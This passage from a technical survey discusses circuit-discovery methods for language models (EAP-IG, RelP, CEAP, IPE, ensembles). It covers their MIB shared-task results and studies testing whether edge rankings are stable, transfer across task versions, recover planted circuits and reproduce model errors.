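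When the ratio is used with the integer program, ratios of 0.6 or more give exactly the same CMD as no ratio, while lower ratios change it on five of the six combinations. This contradicts the formula, because if the best circuit meets the strict condition that 90% of its edges are positive, it also meets the looser condition of 30% and stays the best. Perhaps the solver returned different circuits with nearly equal totals, or the code differs from the printed formula.

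On its own, the integer program improves CMD on three combinations, by no more than 0.006, and CPR on two. In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that it reached much higher total scores than greedy construction, so the optimisation itself worked. They conclude that the scores don't measure the true importance of the edges well enough for a higher total to produce a better circuit. There may be a further reason, since the total is misleading even in the four-path network, where the scores are exact. More accurate scores of the same kind might therefore not help much.

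For the public test set, the researchers used the integer program with the ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. Each version beat the greedy baseline on four of the six task-model combinations, but most of the changes were small. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the gain in CPR fell from 0.25 on the validation set to 0.02 on the public test set. On IOI in Qwen, it fell less, from 0.33 to 0.24. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a method because it did well on the validation set. Averaged over the six combinations, CMD got slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.077.

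The private scores give even less support. On the three combinations for which Mondorf and colleagues report a private baseline, the entry by Nikankin and colleagues has CPR scores of 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04, while unmodified EAP-IG-inputs has 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15. The entry's CMD is the same as that of EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in both models and worse on MCQA, at 0.08 against 0.05.

The entry's one large failure is MCQA in Llama, where its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The EAP-IG-inputs figure comes from the public set, but the baseline's public and private CMD differ by at most 0.03 for the combinations where both are known, so a different test set can hardly account for the gap of 0.31. The paper by Nikankin and colleagues doesn't cover Llama or explain the gap. The entry has a respectable CPR of 1.22 on the same task.

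*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* calls the entry's CMD scores especially strong and suggests that removing inconsistent edges makes a circuit behave more like the whole model. The validation results show the opposite for four of the six combinations. Comparing private scores with public baselines probably made the entry look better than it was.

### Path scores on the benchmark

IPE, the method that isolates single paths, entered the competition with one kind of score and no ensemble. Brunello and colleagues first checked it against the published IOI circuit. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴ on the indirect effect, its paths covered 97.5% of that circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges. The node coverage is a weaker result than it sounds, because a search with a low threshold can reach most of the important heads through some path. Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower edge coverage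 to the far larger number of possible edges.

Their benchmark results, again as CPR / CMD, are much better for one model than for the other:

| Version | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual values | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Ablation | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |

The overview's CPR table correctly lists 0.45 under MCQA in Qwen, but its CMD table wrongly lists the matching 0.54 under arithmetic in Llama, a model that Brunello and colleagues didn't test.

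On IOI in GPT-2 small, IPE scored 2.24, well above the private baseline of 1.89 and above the parallel ensemble's 2.11, so a single well-chosen score can do better than an average of three. The ablation version did much worse on this task. Brunello and colleagues had expected this, because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values.

They think IPE does badly on Qwen because it finds too few edges for a model of that size. More layers mean many more possible paths, and the search keeps scoring new paths through edges it has already found. They suggest a lower threshold or a larger budget, but either would slow the search.

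The way the benchmark calculates CPR supports this explanation. The circuit with half of Qwen's edges, about 90,000, has more weight than any other. If the search has scored only a small part of those edges, the rest of the circuit is filled without information about which edges matter. But a wider search may not be enough. Exact edge patching scores every edge and still does worse on Qwen than EAP-IG-inputs, and IPE, like exact patching, tests one thing at a time.

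### A newer single score

Researchers have developed better single scores since EAP-IG, including GIM, the modified gradient from Edin and colleagues. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that RelP, another modified gradient, is the best attribution method on MIB.

RelP starts from a replacement model, which gives the same output as the real one on the prompt under study but has simpler gradients. It treats three things as constants during the backward pass: the scaling factor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the part of the activation function that decides how much of a neuron's input gets through. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient, as GIM does. The score of a component $v$ is then

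$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual one and $m_{\text{replacement}}$ the task metric in the replacement model. With these rules, the scores in every layer add up to the same total.

RelP takes one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. In their main experiment, on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, they ranked individual MLP neurons and kept the top k. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing those neurons at their average values removed nearly all of that preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result.

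When relevance patching (RelP) treats attention weights as constants, it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the main effect of the S-inhibition heads is to change where the name mover heads attend, so RelP would miss it. A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) doesn't rule this out, because a circuit can perform well without every part of the mechanism.

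Arora and colleagues compare RelP with other attribution methods, so their result doesn't settle whether RelP also beats the hybrid ensemble. But it weakens the case for combining several older scores, because averaging three imperfect gradients is less attractive if a better gradient takes no more compute than one of them.

### When combining is worth it

A single contribution score corresponds to a repeatable experiment, so another researcher can check any position in a signed ranking of these scores with a few runs. An average of three gradient estimates still approximates the result of that experiment. If the average also includes a mask value, it no longer predicts the result of any particular experiment, and we can only judge it by the circuits it produces.

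Combined methods also have more settings to tune. For the sequential ensemble, Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten mask settings, trying only some of the 17,496 possible combinations. With 50 validation prompts for MCQA, some settings will look good by luck. The ratio rule needs a new value for every model and task, which makes it hard to use on a task without a benchmark.

A single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. If an edge's score changes sign from sample to sample, the data don't support ranking that edge among the harmful ones. Researchers can use bootstrapping to find such edges without deleting them. Reporting each score with a proper confidence interval would preserve the score's meaning and let readers see which scores are unstable. It would also avoid the damage to CMD, because every edge would stay in the ranking.

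On current evidence, the hybrid ensemble is a reasonable choice for building circuits that perform as well as possible, but that evidence covers only three pairs of model and task, and most of the gain comes from one of them. For building circuits that match the whole model, no combination of scores has a clear advantage over EAP-IG-inputs on the private test.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* points out that the competition didn't compare running times. The hybrid needs three sets of gradient scores and 1,000 training steps, so running time matters when choosing between one score and several. A researcher could use the same computing time to score more prompts with one method, or to patch the most promising edges exactly. Neither the competition nor its participants' papers tested whether either alternative would work as well.

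## Reliability tests: does the ranking hold, and does it pick the better circuit?

MIB computes its scores from one set of training prompts per task and uses faithfulness to measure how good a circuit is. Researchers have tested both choices. Some repeat the search on new prompts, on new versions of the task, or in models whose circuit they know in advance. Others check whether the more faithful of two circuits behaves more like the model, and whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes.

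### New prompts from the same task

The bootstrapping by Nikankin and colleagues had already shown that some edge scores change sign from sample to sample. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, asked how much the finished circuit changes. For each task they took about 10,000 prompts, drew four separate sets of 1,000 and built a circuit from each. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

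$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

Wu and colleagues think that part of the instability comes from EAP-IG, which gives the gradient at every step the same weight, as if the activation changed evenly while the input moves from the counterfactual to the original. Their own method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), uses the change that actually happens in each step. If $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient there, the score is

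$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)\, g_k$$

A small example shows how this can change a ranking. Let the input $x$ move from 0 to 1. Edge A carries $x^2$ and adds the square of that value to the metric, while edge B carries $x$ and adds 0.8 times that value. Exact patching gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.8. With many small steps, CEAP matches exact patching, but EAP-IG gives A only 0.67, which puts B first.

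Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always orders edges by the size of their exact effects, while EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. The branches in a transformer interact, so the proof doesn't cover transformers. They also tested both methods on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and were similarly faithful.

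Faithfulness also varies widely between single prompts. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 edges was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Wu and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's response by the model's, so it becomes extreme when the model hardly responds to the change of prompt. If the metric changes by 0.50 in the model and 0.40 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8. If it changes by 0.01 in the model and −0.09 in the circuit, the gap is still 0.10, but faithfulness is −9. They therefore advise against using faithfulness to compare prompts, although it remains useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows.

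### Different edges with the same effect

Unstable edges matter less if the different circuits all do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. They took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the model's training data, and added a control set that mixes the bands. They used five Pythia models and drew fresh prompts three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

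They found the circuits with ACDC, which patches edges exactly. The table gives the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits:

| Model | Same frequency band, new draw | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.385 share only about 56% of their edges. Word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but far less than redrawing the prompts does.

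Makou and colleagues then checked whether the edges found in only one band do special work for that band. They started from a core of edges that appear in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band $b$, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

$$\text{transfer efficiency}(b) = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on band } b}$$

The values for the supposedly specific edges ran from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, whereas edges that only helped with rare words would have a value near 0. The supposedly specific edges therefore help with all words about equally. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three draws, compared with 57–82% of the core edges.

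The core alone recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that most of the conditions share brings this to at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests repeating the search on several samples and keeping the edges that turn up in most of them, as Makou and colleagues recommend. Doing so raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

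A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. To check for this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two different rules depending on a cue, and their procedure did detect the difference. The procedure could still miss an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, or specialisation at particular token positions. It also depends on keeping only the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, as many studies do, can make the circuit's accuracy appear as much as 85 points higher.

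### New versions of the task

Changing the sentence template alters the circuit more than redrawing the words does. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in various templates and built a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Because a task can be worded in endless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. They also tried models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which tend to have smaller circuits. Overlap between templates rose, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose too, so this is weak evidence that the model had merged its circuits for one task.

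Makou and colleagues' standard requires running one version's circuit on the other version to show that the mechanisms differ; low overlap isn't enough. Wu and colleagues report one such case, in which patching a circuit from another prompt encouraged singular verbs instead of the intended plural ones.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on other versions. They made 32 versions of four tasks, changing the syntax (active or passive, for example), the complexity (two people or three) or the domain (names or single letters). They found a circuit for each version with EAP-IG, using 600 prompts and the top 5% of edges, and measured its faithfulness on the other versions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the version's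 own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the entity binding task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect one kind of prompt. The 86 one-way transfers are also ambiguous, because one version's circuit may contain everything the other version needs, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the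 clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

Edge overlap would have predicted these results poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both. Makou and colleagues found an index of 0.37 between circuits that transfer well. The two studies don't conflict, because Makou and colleagues changed only which words appear, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure of some prompts and the amount of information in others.

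Averaging scores over a mixed dataset can hide separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The faithfulness scores don't show that this circuit combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their patterns of edge scores before averaging, which would give each group its own ranking.

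### Planted circuits

Researchers can also test a ranking on a model built to contain a known circuit. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of small transformers made for this purpose. The designers write a simple program and assign each of its steps to specific components of a transformer. They then train the transformer until swapping activations between inputs changes its answer in the same way that the matching swap would change the program's output. They also penalise any effect from components that were not assigned a step.

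This makes it possible to grade a ranking directly. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the planted circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists these results:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
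| EAP with learned constants as replacements | 0.77 |
| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |

The rankings are clearly better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.71–0.81 still leaves many errors. Of every 1,000 edges outside the planted circuit, 190 to 290 on average rank above a randomly chosen planted edge. A circuit built from the top-ranked edges could therefore contain more wrong edges than right ones.

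The order of the methods is also unexpected. EAP-IG-inputs has the lowest AUROC of the five, although it was the strongest of the older methods on natural models. EAP with mean ablation does better here, but its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.29, hardly above that of random circuits. Evidently, a method that is good at finding planted edges won't necessarily find faithful circuits in a natural model, or vice versa. The table has no InterpBench scores for exact edge patching, IPE or the ensembles.

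A planted circuit should be easier to find in some ways, because training suppresses effects from outside the plan. That should leave little of the redundancy and backup behaviour that complicates GPT-2 small. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits found by EAP-IG matched the answers of planted models at least 99.7% of the time on average in each of ten tasks. On natural models, the average was 98% for IOI but only 83% for completing acronyms.

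Planted models are strange in other ways. Ordinary EAP did well on most of the ten tasks, but on one of them its circuit matched the model only 26% of the time. It can also be unclear which edges belong to the planted circuit. For one task, the program's diagram translates into 30 edges, but Geng and colleagues needed 587 to reproduce what the planted components do, because each component sends its output to many places. An AUROC therefore depends on which list of edges the tester treats as correct.

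### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues mainly asked whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They used four tasks in natural models: IOI, greater-than and acronyms in GPT-2 small, and docstrings in a four-layer model. For each task they drew 30 sets of 100 prompts and ran four discovery methods on each set: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. Every circuit was the same size as the one previously published for its task.

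They then graded each circuit $S$ on two further sets of 100 prompts:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_S)\big]$$

$$Q(S) = \text{proportion of held-out prompts where } S \text{ and the model give the same answer}$$

$F$ is faithfulness, measured here by how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the model's. $Q$ is the reference standard, and it counts agreement with the model even when the model is wrong. (For greater-than, any year above the start year counts as a success.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$. These are the proportions of misranked pairs, with the average loss in $Q$ from choosing the wrong circuit in brackets, in percentage points:

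| Method | Values from other prompts | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The columns differ in what the researchers substitute for the signals outside the circuit when they measure faithfulness. $Q$ always uses values from other prompts, so the first column is the fairest comparison. Using the logit difference or a difference in probabilities instead of KL divergence gave similar rates.

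The losses in the first column are small. With 100 test prompts, one or two percentage points amount to one or two prompts, and the rates count every difference in $Q$, however small, so some of the misranked pairs are probably noise. But some losses were larger in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing random parts of the published ones with parts outside them. On the natural models, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the circuit pairs, depending on the task, and about one in nine of the misranked pairs lost at least five points.

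Which circuit is better is also debatable. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 51% and the wrong one 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives them 90% and 10%. KL divergence ranks A far above B because A's probabilities are nearly identical to the model's, while agreement ranks B higher because A's answer flips. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree in this way and that $Q$ tests behaviour rather than mechanism. Their result shows that faithfulness is an unreliable guide to a circuit's answers, but not that it picks the wrong mechanism.

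They attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion: patching everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and one circuit may perform better than another on these unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the model's own signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, this made faithfulness prefer the circuit with the higher $Q$. They allowed up to 50 random attempts per pair, so some reversals were probably due to luck, but each one also had to work on prompts they hadn't used in the search. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

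When two circuits have nearly the same faithfulness, it therefore makes sense to compare their answers on new prompts before choosing.

### The model's mistakes

A high rate of agreement can hide a complete failure on the prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small makes an error on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so a test with 100 prompts contains about one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 prompts to collect 884 errors, and measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. With mean ablation outside the circuit, they found:

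| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published IOI circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 in this test, yet it gives the right answer on 85% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. A circuit found by EAP-IG with a fifth of the model's edges reproduces more of the model's errors, but still fails to reproduce most of them.

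The model's errors tend to be close calls, which any small change can flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers where the model's preference was equally weak. On some of MIB's science questions, this removed the gap in agreement between the two. On IOI it hardly narrowed the gap: the published circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the model's right answers and 14.8% of its wrong ones.

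A ranking can miss the parts behind these errors because it averages scores across prompts. Suppose a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on the 0.9% of prompts that the model gets wrong, and has no effect on the others. Its average score is about −0.03, less than 1% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The head would rank very low by signed or absolute score, even though it causes every error.

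A ranking that keeps only helpful parts can also produce a circuit that corrects the model's errors instead of explaining them. Suppose the helpful parts add 2 to the logit difference on some prompt and the harmful ones subtract 3. The model answers wrongly by a margin of 1, but a circuit with only the helpful parts answers correctly by a margin of 2. The better such a circuit performs, the more errors it is likely to correct. Including harmful parts isn't enough to solve this, though. The published IOI circuit contains the negative name movers, and Zhang and colleagues selected edges for EAP-IG by absolute score, which can keep harmful edges too.

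Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding missing parts to the published circuit worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads at particular token positions that would help the circuit reproduce errors, and added 63 of these head–position pairs. On new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41% at most.

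Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find out what the additions do. The additions had made the circuit reproduce 137 more of the model's errors. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model wrongly continues with "Courtney". When only the changed output of the S-inhibition heads was sent into the queries of the name movers, the original circuit made the same mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. Part of the change comes from the object in the sentence. Replacing the information about that object with information about a snack restored the right answer on 107 of the 137. The original ranking had therefore found the heads that carry the mistake but not the inputs that cause it.

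### Whether these failures count against a ranking

The unstable edge sets may not count against a ranking, because it doesn't have to find a unique circuit. If a model has several interchangeable routes, a method that returns any one of them has found something real. The copying experiments support this, but only for circuits that have been tested on each other's prompts. Equal performance also doesn't prove that two circuits use the same mechanism, as the circuit found on mixed addition and entity-binding prompts shows.

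Another reply is that a ranking can serve one aim and fail at another. A signed ranking suits a researcher who wants to know what lets GPT-2 small find the right name, and who loses little by ignoring 1% of the prompts. Someone who wants to diagnose wrong answers needs to find the harmful parts and the rarely active ones. They could rank parts on the errors alone and keep that list separate, much as Rai and colleagues build a circuit for each group of prompts. This may work better than using one averaged ranking for both aims, although the experiments on IOI errors didn't compare the two approaches.

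### Which tests used exact patching

Much of this evidence concerns estimates of patching effects, whose own errors could account for some of the instability.

| Study | How the researchers obtained the circuits |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Gradient estimates (EAP-IG and CEAP) |
| Makou and colleagues | Exact edge patching in sequence (ACDC), with gradient estimates as a check |
| Rai and colleagues | EAP-IG, with EAP and edge patching as checks for mixed tasks |
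| InterpBench scores in the shared-task table | Gradient estimates |
| Geng and colleagues | EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and trained masks, plus random edits of published circuits |
| Zhang and colleagues | A published circuit based on path patching, plus ACDC, EAP-IG and trained masks |

Only Zhang and colleagues used path patching itself, and they used it to trace errors rather than to test whether a ranking is stable. None of these studies repeated a full path patching ranking on new prompts.

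The ACDC results are the closest substitute. They show that the instability persists with exact patching, so gradient errors can't be the whole explanation. But part of the instability may come from the order in which ACDC removes edges, since a tiny difference in the data can determine which of two redundant edges stays. Scoring each edge separately in the intact model would avoid this, but both redundant edges would then consistently score near zero.
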